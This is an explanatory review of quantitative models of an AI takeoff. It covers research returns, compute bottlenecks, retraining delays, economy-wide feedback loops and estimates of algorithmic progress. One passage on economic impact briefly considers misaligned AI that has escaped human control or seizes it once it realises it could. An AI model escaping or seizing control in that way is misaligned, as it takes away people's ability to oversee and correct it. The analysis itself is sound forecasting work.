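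Davidson adds that a shortage of compute stops an acceleration only if it blocks every route to better AI. Progress could continue through scaffolding or better training data even if new architectures needed huge experiments. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by at least 5 orders of magnitude within a year.

### How close to zero ρ has to be

The peak depends enormously on where ρ falls between −0.2 and 0, although Davidson expects compute to matter little in the early stages of a takeoff for any ρ in that range.

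With ρ at 0, a 1% increase in labour always raises research input by 0.5%. With a negative ρ, the gain shrinks as labour outgrows compute. At −0.2, the gain is 0.5% today but falls to 0.2% once AI has multiplied research labour by 900, the point at which Forethought's takeoff begins. Because improvements also get harder to find, progress keeps accelerating only if each 1% of extra labour adds at least 0.5/r per cent to research input, where r is the returns to software research.

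Putting these numbers into Forethought's law gives a rough threshold for ρ, though not a published one. Progress accelerates after full automation only if ρ is above this threshold. If ρ is below it, the initial jump is the peak. The threshold is about −0.05 with r at its median of 1.2, about −0.20 with r at 2.4, and −0.27 with r at 3.6.

If ρ is −0.1, the run that starts at r = 2.4 accelerates only briefly. It starts at 8 times the recent software pace and peaks at about 10 times that pace, instead of 437 times. The peak falls from about 220 OOMs a year to 5.

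This calculation probably overstates the bottleneck. Forethought had already lowered its estimate of r because compute for experiments would stop growing, so using a negative ρ as well counts part of the same effect twice. It also doesn't account for experiments needing less compute as software improves. Still, the calculation shows how much Forethought's highest peaks depend on setting σ at exactly 1, and Davidson thinks the corresponding ρ of 0 is probably a little too high.

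### The time an improvement takes to return

A company with unlimited chips would still have to wait for experimental results. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard model of research puts no hard limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. With infinitely many brilliant researchers, it predicts infinite progress in five minutes, before any of them could finish an experiment.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) includes a delay in the feedback. An improvement raises research productivity only after a time τ, once developers have trained, tested and deployed a new AI system that includes it.

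Suppose a lucky discovery puts a project slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The better AI will speed up research after the delay, but the project already faces harder problems because it has moved further ahead. Burtsev's reproduction number R is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. If R is above 1, the lead grows. Writing ξ (xi) for the size of the lead,

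dξ/dt = −h × ξ(t) + h × R × ξ(t − τ),

where h is the speed of progress multiplied by the rate at which it gets harder. More research effort raises h. To find how fast the lead grows, try ξ = e^(gt), which gives

1 + g/h = R × e^(−gτ).

As research effort grows without limit, g/h goes to zero and the growth rate g approaches ln(R)/τ. With finite effort, the left-hand side is larger, so g must be smaller. The project's lead therefore multiplies by at most R in each delay period, regardless of the number of researchers.

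For R = 1.5, the lead takes at least about 5 months to double if the delay is 3 months, and at least about 1.7 months if the delay is 1 month. Burtsev uses a 6-month delay in his main scenarios, so the minimum there is about 10 months.

This bounds how quickly a small lead can grow, but it doesn't bound the growth of capability. The formula reaches its limit when underlying progress becomes infinitely fast. It also treats the speed of progress and the strength of the feedback as roughly steady while the lead grows, but both would be changing quickly near the peak of a takeoff.

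In the fastest of Burtsev's scenarios, AI gets from a level he labels AGI (artificial general intelligence) to one he labels superintelligence in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without feedback. Each improvement in that scenario takes half a year to feed back into AI progress. That is longer than the whole step, so all the feedback during the step comes from improvements made before AI reached the AGI level. Burtsev chose both levels and the strength of the feedback for illustration, but the scenario shows that progress can reach a very high peak speed even when the delay is long.

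### Spending software progress on shorter training runs

Companies could also shorten training runs. Training a leading model from scratch can take months, and if software improved several times over during a single run, the new model would be out of date before it was finished. But a company can use better software to train an equally good model sooner instead of a better model in the same time.

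Forethought models this choice in its retraining variant. Each time progress becomes twice as fast, the company halves the length of its training runs, which uses up one doubling of software. If software previously had to double five times for the pace of progress to double, it now has to double six times.

Yearly totals barely change, but the highest peaks fall. Applying the rule to the run that starts at r = 2.4 reduces the maximum from about 437 to about 275 times the recent software pace. The run that starts at r = 1.2 still peaks at about 10 times the recent pace, because its pace never doubles after the initial jump.

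The rule also requires very short training runs. In the faster example, the pace rises about 34-fold between the start of the takeoff and the peak. A training run that takes 100 days at the start would have to take about three days at the peak, and a 30-day run would have to take less than one day.

The length of those runs when the takeoff begins also matters. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that retraining makes progress accelerate more slowly but doesn't stop the acceleration. In its spreadsheet model, retraining makes the takeoff last about three times as long if the initial training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. Unless the other settings are very extreme, the takeoff lasts more than 10 months with 100-day runs and more than 7 months with 30-day runs. The paper's simpler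 theoretical analysis finds a smaller slowdown because it assumes that companies have already made their training runs very short by the time the takeoff starts.

A longer takeoff can have a high peak if the extra months come at the beginning, while training runs are long. The peak depends more on how short those runs can eventually become. Fine-tuning and scaffolding can improve an AI system without training it from scratch, so some gains could feed back into AI research much sooner than a new model could. If the other gains had to wait for full training runs that companies couldn't shorten below a few weeks, the fastest takeoffs in Forethought's model would be impossible, because they require new AI researchers to appear within days.

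### Too few chips to use what the software allows

Compute could also limit the peak later, if software made more capable AI possible but companies didn't have enough chips for it. Burtsev adds this constraint to a slower scenario in which AI takes about 12 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much effective compute as AGI, and that the available infrastructure supports about 28% more each year.

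If eight times as much compute as AGI needs is available when the software reaches AGI level, compute never limits progress. With only twice as much, infrastructure takes nearly 16 years to reach what superintelligence needs, so progress slows. With three quarters of what AGI needs, even AGI is delayed.

Burtsev picked these numbers as illustrations, and 28% a year is far below the recent four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute. If available compute kept growing at the recent rate, the wait would fall from nearly 16 years to less than 3.

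## The view that the wider economy sets the pace

AI that can do most cognitive work would help end a shortage of chips by earning money to buy more, helping to design better ones and perhaps running the factories that produce them. Some economists and forecasters therefore model takeoff as the automation of cognitive work across the whole economy. In these models, the speed of takeoff depends on investment, chip production and how quickly businesses adopt AI, as well as on software.

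The best-known model of this kind is Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023 by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Epoch AI built the interactive version that Riché used. The model's forecasts are now mostly of historical interest, but later models still build on its structure.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

Davidson starts by estimating how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much. With 2020 software, that means 10^32 FLOP for the weaker AI and 10^36 for the stronger.

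The evidence for this guess is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson thinks crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or 5 OOMs. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. In humans, a 10% bigger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as big might add 120. A model ten times as big might need 100 times the training compute, or 2 OOMs.

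The brain comparison doesn't account for how uneven AI's abilities are. A system that is much better at some tasks than others could automate a fifth of cognitive work long before it could do the rest, which would widen the gap. Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible.

### Adding up the speed

As in Riché's model, effective compute is the product of software efficiency, operations per dollar and spending, so the speed across the gap is the sum of their growth rates.

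Davidson expects investment to jump once companies and governments "wake up" to how much money AI could make. His best guess is that this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. The table gives his growth rates after that point, assuming that only human investment drives progress. It separates the world's total spending on AI computing from the share that goes to the largest training run.

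| Source of growth | Pace after the wake-up | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI computing | Doubles every 3 years | 0.10 |
| Operations per dollar | Doubles every 3 years at first | 0.10 |
| Software | Doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |
| Largest run's share of the world's AI computing | Doubles about once a year, up to a cap | 0.31 |
| Total | | 0.65 |

Davidson rounds the total to 0.7. Once the largest run's share reaches its cap, the speed falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year, so crossing 4 OOMs takes around 8 years.

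These rates look slow today. If software improved threefold a year, which is the best-known estimate, the same calculation would give about 4 years instead of 8. Davidson chose a cautious figure for software because he thought progress on the most general AI might be slower than in the narrow fields that researchers had measured.

### What partly automated research adds

The full model adds the work done by AI. It has three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that each function combines capital, human labour and effective compute. The output of each helps determine how much capital, compute and automation are available at the next time step.

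Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in some area of research. The human researchers can then concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each task. If AI at least matches that output on its own half, research doubles. More AI labour raises it further, but the human tasks increasingly hold it back. With Davidson's best guess for this bottleneck, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies research by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)³:

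| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

Automation elsewhere in the economy also helps, because it raises output, which pays for larger training runs. If economic growth rises from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run grows 4 percentage points faster.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the full model without AI automation takes about 12 years to cross the gap. This is longer than the simple sum because the full model includes more bottlenecks. Automation shortens the time to about 5 years. When Davidson ran the model with many randomly drawn parameters, the median gap shrank to 3.3 OOMs, because very large gaps don't fit with AI that is easy to develop. The median duration fell to about 4 years. Allowing for AI research to be easier to automate than the rest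 of the economy lowers the median duration to about 3 years.

The table in Davidson's report gives a median of 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The page that accompanies the tool gives 3.6 years, but this difference is small compared with the spread.

### How a duration hides the peak

Four OOMs in 5 years averages 0.8 OOMs a year, slightly below the recent pace of all AI progress. Progress is much faster than this average near the end, because each automated task speeds up the automation of the next.

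A small example, much simpler than Davidson's simulation, shows by how much. Let u be the fraction of the gap already crossed. Without automation, crossing 4 OOMs takes 12 years, or 0.33 OOMs a year. Suppose automation multiplies that speed by 1/(1 − u)^1.5. Adding up the time spent at each point gives

duration = 12 × ∫₀¹ (1 − u)^1.5 du = 12/2.5 = 4.8 years.

This is almost exactly Davidson's result, yet the speed becomes infinite as u approaches 1. The takeoff has a perfectly ordinary duration and no maximum speed at all. Something has to cap the speed-up, and the choice of cap hardly shows in the duration:

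| Largest speed-up from automation | Duration (years) | Highest speed at an instant (OOMs a year) | Highest speed over a month (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.96 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 times | 4.80 | 33 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 times | 4.80 | 333 | 9.5 |

Raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 shortens the takeoff by about a day, so even an accurate estimate of the duration wouldn't show which of the last two rows is right. The cap is also hard to guess. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold.

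In some of his simulated takeoffs, the fastest part could come early instead. In most of the takeoffs that last less than a year, the gap is small and the largest training run still uses only a small share of the world's chips. Developers can then cross much of the gap just by using more of the existing chips, but this can no longer speed up progress once the share reaches its cap. The model also leaves out delays in training and deploying new systems, which would matter most when progress is fastest.

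### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and building and running the factories that make chips. In the table, "room" is how far each loop could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

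| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build a new chip factory | 80% | 5 |

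The software loop will probably start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can watch and record their own researchers. Chip research depends more on skills that specialists pass on in person, and chip production needs capable robots.

The slowest loop is also the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they build new ones, and any improvement in their design makes it more than double. Software progress may not accelerate, because ideas get harder to find. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology together, and 90% from all three loops. Their estimates ignore regulation and conflict, and they say they are less confident than usual in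 the note's methods and conclusions.

The time of the maximum speed depends on which loops are strong enough. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three scenarios:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip design are not enough to accelerate progress. The takeoff starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and becomes extremely fast only once AI and robots are expanding chip production.
- In the bumpy scenario, a burst of software progress slows down after about 3 OOMs, and chips drive a second, larger acceleration later.
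- In the rapid scenario, software gains at least 6 OOMs within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip-making so much that progress never noticeably slows.

In the first two scenarios, AI becomes far more capable than people only after long delays and a large industrial expansion. The fastest period could then come years after AI takes over AI research, and a model of software alone would leave it out.

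### How fast progress could eventually become

In an appendix, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate the highest speed that these loops might reach. At the recent pace, effective compute takes three years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every day, the same growth would take ten days, about a hundredth of the time. At that speed, 110 OOMs a year, the 12 OOMs of room in software would run out in 40 days, and the 23 OOMs in all three loops in about 11 weeks.

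For software, the argument is that developers could build and test some improvements to a trained model within a day. Epoch AI estimates that selected improvements of this kind are each equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in effective compute. But gaining 12 orders of magnitude this way would take 8 to 17 such improvements, one every few days. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill accept that these improvements will eventually run out, and that the time it takes to train a new model would then limit progress.

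For chip production, they use the fruit fly as evidence. A fly grows from egg to adult in 7 days and can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a pair could become about 200 adults in 8 days, and the total amount of fly brain would double roughly every day. General-purpose computing hardware may take longer to copy than a fly's brain, which can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can. But evolution probably didn't find the fastest possible way to reproduce computing power.

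The fly is a weak guide to how fast an industry could grow, because it feeds on what other organisms have already made, while a self-copying chip industry would have to mine its own ore and build its own power stations. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill present the figure as a theoretical limit, not a forecast. They add that regulation could keep progress well below it, or that progress could reach physical limits before it had time to accelerate that far.

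Even so, the figure is a useful check on other models. For example, Forethought's r = 2.4 run peaks at about 220 OOMs a year, twice this limit.

### When two weak loops accelerate together

Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can still do so together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for this. In its model, research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if the combined effect of these loops outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

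Cunningham and colleagues adopt a condition under which progress accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix is above 1. To build the matrix, they list everything that AI development accumulates, such as software, data and compute for training. Each entry is the elasticity of one item's yearly increase with respect to the stock of that item or another.

To see what that means, take just two items, software A and chips K:

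dA/dt = A^0.8 × K^0.3

dK/dt = A^0.3 × K^0.8.

The matrix consists of the exponents:

| | 1% more software | 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in software | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Yearly gain in chips | +0.3% | +0.8% |

If the number of chips is fixed, the elasticity for software is 0.8, so its growth rate falls. The same goes for chips if software is fixed. But if both rise by 1%, both yearly gains rise by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1%, and both growth rates go up. The factor 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue. In general, two loops that don't accelerate alone accelerate together when the product of their cross-effects is larger than the product of the amounts by which their own elasticities fall short of 1. Here, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 is larger than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

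If A and K both start at 1 and time is in years, the speed of software progress is as follows.

| Year | Chips fixed (OOMs a year) | Chips growing too (OOMs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 4.3 |

With both loops running, the speed becomes infinite after ten years, so this model needs a ceiling as much as the one-variable version did.

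The eigenvalue also doesn't determine the timing of a takeoff. Suppose chip production responds ten times more slowly, so that the second equation has a factor of 0.1 in front. The exponents don't change, so the eigenvalue is still 1.1. But software progress slows for the first eight and a half years, from 0.43 to 0.25 OOMs a year, and accelerates only after enough new chips have arrived. During the slowdown, an observer could easily conclude that the takeoff had ended, even though progress would become infinitely fast after about 30 years.

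The 2026 paper gives a much earlier date. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, in which automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result as long as automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough. That condition matters because the speed of adoption is one of the main points in dispute.

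Ho and Whitfill object that standard models put no limit on parallel research, and their objection applies to economy-wide models too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a similar objection but still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though perhaps a later one.

### A software peak that comes too soon for the economy

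The wider economy might be too slow to affect the takeoff's peak speed. In Forethought's run with r = 2.4, software progress peaks after three and a half months, long before a data centre ordered on the first day of the takeoff could open. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration partly for this reason.

This view is convincing for new factories and data centres, but less so for existing chips, because companies can pay to reallocate those much faster than they can build new capacity. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can run through a single company, whose better models bring in revenue that buys more chips, and that this is clearly happening already. A company at the start of a takeoff could rent its rivals' chips, or switch its own from serving customers to research. Under Forethought's exponents, a company with ten times as many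 chips would make software progress about four times as fast. The economy could therefore raise even a short software peak by reallocating existing chips.

If returns to software research are below 1, however, software progress slows after the initial jump until more chips arrive, as in the two-variable example. The takeoff could then reach its highest speed much later, driven by chip technology and production, and that speed would depend on how quickly industry can expand.

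### Capability and economic impact

The economy may respond to a peak in AI capability only much later, because companies first have to reorganise their work around AI, and many jobs also need machines, buildings or energy. Davidson guesses that unlimited copies of an AI that could do every cognitive task would raise world output only about sixfold until people built more equipment. He has also estimated that AI will go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about 3 years, but that businesses will take around 10 years to use it for nearly all of them, assuming it does what people want.

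Economists disagree widely about how much AI will increase economic growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, with economists who think world output could grow by more than 30% a year. Their model, GATE, produces surges in growth more easily than they had expected.

Today, an economy that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than twice the output. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that growth could become very fast if AI can flexibly replace workers, because the economy could then reinvest its output in labour as well as machines. Doubling both would double output, and new ideas would raise it further, so growth would accelerate. But each round of reinvestment takes as long as building the machines and chips, so this argument gives no reason to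 expect the economy to keep up with software that doubles in days.

Slow adoption offers only limited reassurance about safety. It gives people more time to adjust to changes in jobs and prices, but the people checking new AI systems have to keep up with capabilities even if economic output grows slowly. AI that had escaped human control could also affect the world without businesses adopting it. Davidson expects AI's impact to rise faster than its capabilities if AI is misaligned, because the impact could jump when AI systems first realised that they could take control. Those systems would still need electricity, chips and, for physical work, robots or people willing to help.

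## Do research returns and remaining room allow acceleration?

Factories and power stations take years to build, so any peak in speed during the first months of a takeoff has to come mainly from better software. In Forethought's model, the height of that peak depends most on r, the returns to software research, and on how far software can still improve. Researchers can't observe either quantity for a future takeoff, so they infer r from past AI research and estimate the remaining room for improvement largely by reasoning about how efficient learning could be.

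### What r measures

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains r with an imaginary AI that improves itself by writing research papers. At first, its computers can run one copy, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months, after which the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, two copies need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four copies need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two copies finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

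Progress accelerates if each doubling of software takes less than twice as much work as the last. This is equivalent to r being above 1, where r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the work triples with each doubling, r is about 0.6, and if it grows by half, r is about 1.7.

Improvements also get harder for human researchers, so we can use their record to estimate research returns. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared research effort with efficiency gains in several fields of software.

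| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where the estimate of 0.825 would mean that progress slows down. Eth and Davidson give most weight to computer vision because it resembles frontier AI more closely than the other fields.

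These estimates depend on how well anyone can measure research effort. The vision estimate uses the number of researchers in the field, which leaves out changes in their average skill. Erdil and colleagues also warn against the popular shortcut of dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. This gives the right answer only if software improves at a steady rate, and it overstates returns when progress is slowing. In chess, it probably overstates them substantially.

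### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought starts from the vision estimate and adjusts it five times to suit a takeoff on a fixed stock of computers.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 | Data |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Some data, then judgement |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
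| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 | Two measurements in image recognition |
| Returns worsen before the takeoff begins | 1.2 | Extrapolation from an estimate of the limits |

The first adjustment counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of research labour. Using 1.7 instead of two, as machine-learning experiments suggest, would give a final r of 1.0, and using 2.5, the figure from studies of human productivity, would give 1.5.

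Developers add post-training improvements, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, after the main training run. These improvements can make AI both faster and more capable, but they may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The factor of 1.45 is a compromise between these possibilities. The cut from 4 to 3 is also a compromise, since growing compute has allowed more small experiments but not more at the scale of leading models.

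Forethought's next adjustment to r has better evidence behind it. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, better image-recognition algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of compute every nine months. OpenAI instead tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, and found that it halved every 16 months. Forethought attributes the difference to algorithms that help only on larger hardware, and multiplies r by 9/16 to remove their effect. But the two studies used different methods, which may explain part of the difference.

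For the last adjustment, Forethought assumes that software is about 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) from its limits and will advance 3 OOMs by 2030. If returns fall linearly, r falls by 30%. Forethought's variant that starts from today's AI puts the limits about 14 OOMs away. In that case, r would fall only to 1.3, and the peak would rise from about 10 times the recent pace of software progress to 15 times.

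All these adjustments are proportional, so an error in the starting value produces the same percentage error in the final value. Starting with the chess estimate would give a final value of 0.7. Forethought's wide range for r allows for such errors.

As a check, Forethought also estimates r from efficiency gains, ignoring gains in capability, and gets 1 to 2 before the three downward adjustments. Including them would reduce the estimate to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on AI researchers becoming more capable, as well as needing less compute to run.

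### The strength of feedback today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Their condition multiplies three elasticities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it with the growth-rate shortcut. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Research effort combines human labour, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. Staff numbers and chips have both roughly tripled each year, so effort has too, and the return is ln 3/ln 3 = 1.

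The effect of algorithms on capability is estimated from the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against the natural logarithm of training compute. The slope is about 6.5. This estimate relies on the assumption that better algorithms raise the index just as much as extra compute does.

The effect of capability on research effort is almost unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be for progress to accelerate. Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

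Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have more recently reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. That works out to about 9% per point, so the feedback falls short of the threshold. Reaching it would have required roughly a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity over those 16 points.

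Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. Research effort also rises less than human productivity, because labour is only one of the inputs to research. If labour has a weight of a third, even a fourfold productivity gain raises research effort by only 3% per point.

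The true figure may be higher, mainly because 9% is an average over a year or more of rapid change. If AI had been nearly useless for the first 8 points and all the benefit had come in the last 8, the recent effect would be about 17% per point, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a separate note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

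### How much of research AI would have to take over

A second method in the paper estimates the uncertain middle term without surveys. Under its assumptions, the term equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a number that describes how well a better model substitutes for more AI labour. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference put that number at 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point.

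Together with the 15% threshold, this implies that better AI alone could sustain an acceleration only if running AI researchers took up between half and all of research spending. The paper doesn't state this result. No AI company publishes that share, but most research compute has gone to experiments. In 2024, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute, and final training runs used the rest.

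But the share could change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth also affects the first term of the condition, but Cunningham and colleagues leave it out because they don't know how much weight to give it. If such agents made up 5% of research spending, research effort would have grown much faster than threefold a year. The return to research would drop to about 0.7, and the threshold would rise to 21% per point.

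The calculation also leaves out improvements that make AI cheaper to run, which would let a company employ more AI researchers on the same chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show that this separate loop could cause an acceleration even when the main one is too weak. Their evidence suggests that it is weak at the moment. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress mostly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, though, and AI is improving on another measure. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its models from 2025.

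Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would replace these guesses. The table gives the most important requests.

| Unknown | What researchers have now | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Estimates of 3 to 10 times a year | The training compute of models released since 2024 |
| Growth of research effort | Total headcounts and chip counts | Yearly spending on researchers, experiments and inference |
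| Effect of better AI on research | Self-reported gains | A randomised trial with stronger and weaker models |
| Effect of algorithms on capability | The effect of compute, assumed to be the same | Efficiency measurements at several scales |
| How well labour replaces compute | Inconclusive data on prices | Experiments that vary a team's staff and compute |

The randomised trial matters most, because it would measure the term for which almost no evidence exists. It should compare models several points apart, since the effect of a single point would be hard to separate from ordinary differences between teams. For the last row, companies could start with a much cheaper survey, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

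### How fast software is improving

The threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, compares this with two similar estimates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that the growth was about fourfold a year, and a study of falling AI prices found that it was threefold.

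Estimates that include post-training vary much more. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of a factor of 3.5 a year, while MIRI estimates a factor of 16 to 60 a year for catch-up progress. Anson Ho of Epoch AI offers a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

The disagreement comes partly from the methods. One approach picks a level of capability and draws a line through the models that reached it with the least compute. Few models qualify, so a single unusual one can produce an absurd rate, such as 30,000 times a year. Another approach fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once, but it usually assumes that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Ho used that assumption in earlier work and acknowledges Whitfill's criticism that dropping it could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

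This uncertainty is large enough to reverse Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. The frontier of the ECI has recently risen by 14 points a year. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year over the same period, it would account for nearly 10 of those points. Software would then have improved only about 1.9-fold a year, and the threshold would be 26% per point. But Ho says that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. If compute didn't grow at all, all 14 points came from software, which must have improved about 8.6-fold a year. The threshold would then be 8%, just below the estimated 9%.

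These figures use the paper's other assumptions, including its slope of 6.5. They show why data on the training compute of recent models, which companies mostly keep secret, would be so useful for this question.

### Gains that come from growing compute

Takeoff models need an estimate of how fast software would improve if compute stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that much of the measured software progress might not continue without compute growth.

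"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines what produced the 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of language-model algorithms that Epoch AI estimated for 2012 to 2023. The researchers removed modern features one at a time from a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models. Most features had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a standard earlier design. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so combining improvements measured individually can overstate progress.

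Next, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and extrapolating this trend to the much larger runs of 2023 let them account for a total gain of 3,360 times. Measured in OOMs, 88% of that gain came from switching to Transformers and dividing compute better between model size and training data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale.

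A developer who kept training at 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by modern standards, from 2012 to 2023 might have gained only a factor of 20 (1.3 OOMs) from better algorithms, compared with about 3,000 (3.5 OOMs) for a developer at the frontier.

The apparent rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the design used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers with the same efficient layout, each trained with more compute than the last. Their algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at about twice that of ordinary Transformers. The series involves no new discoveries, so all of the 63% growth comes from larger training runs.

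The evidence for this has gaps. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, a small error in the trend would become a large one. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on Transformers. The study stops in 2023 and doesn't test reasoning models or improvements in data.

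Data could be the largest omission. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the measured gains come from better training data, and points to the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, roughly $1 billion each. Better data could explain why capabilities kept improving when training compute hardly grew. If so, less of the progress depends on scale than Gundlach and colleagues' figures suggest.

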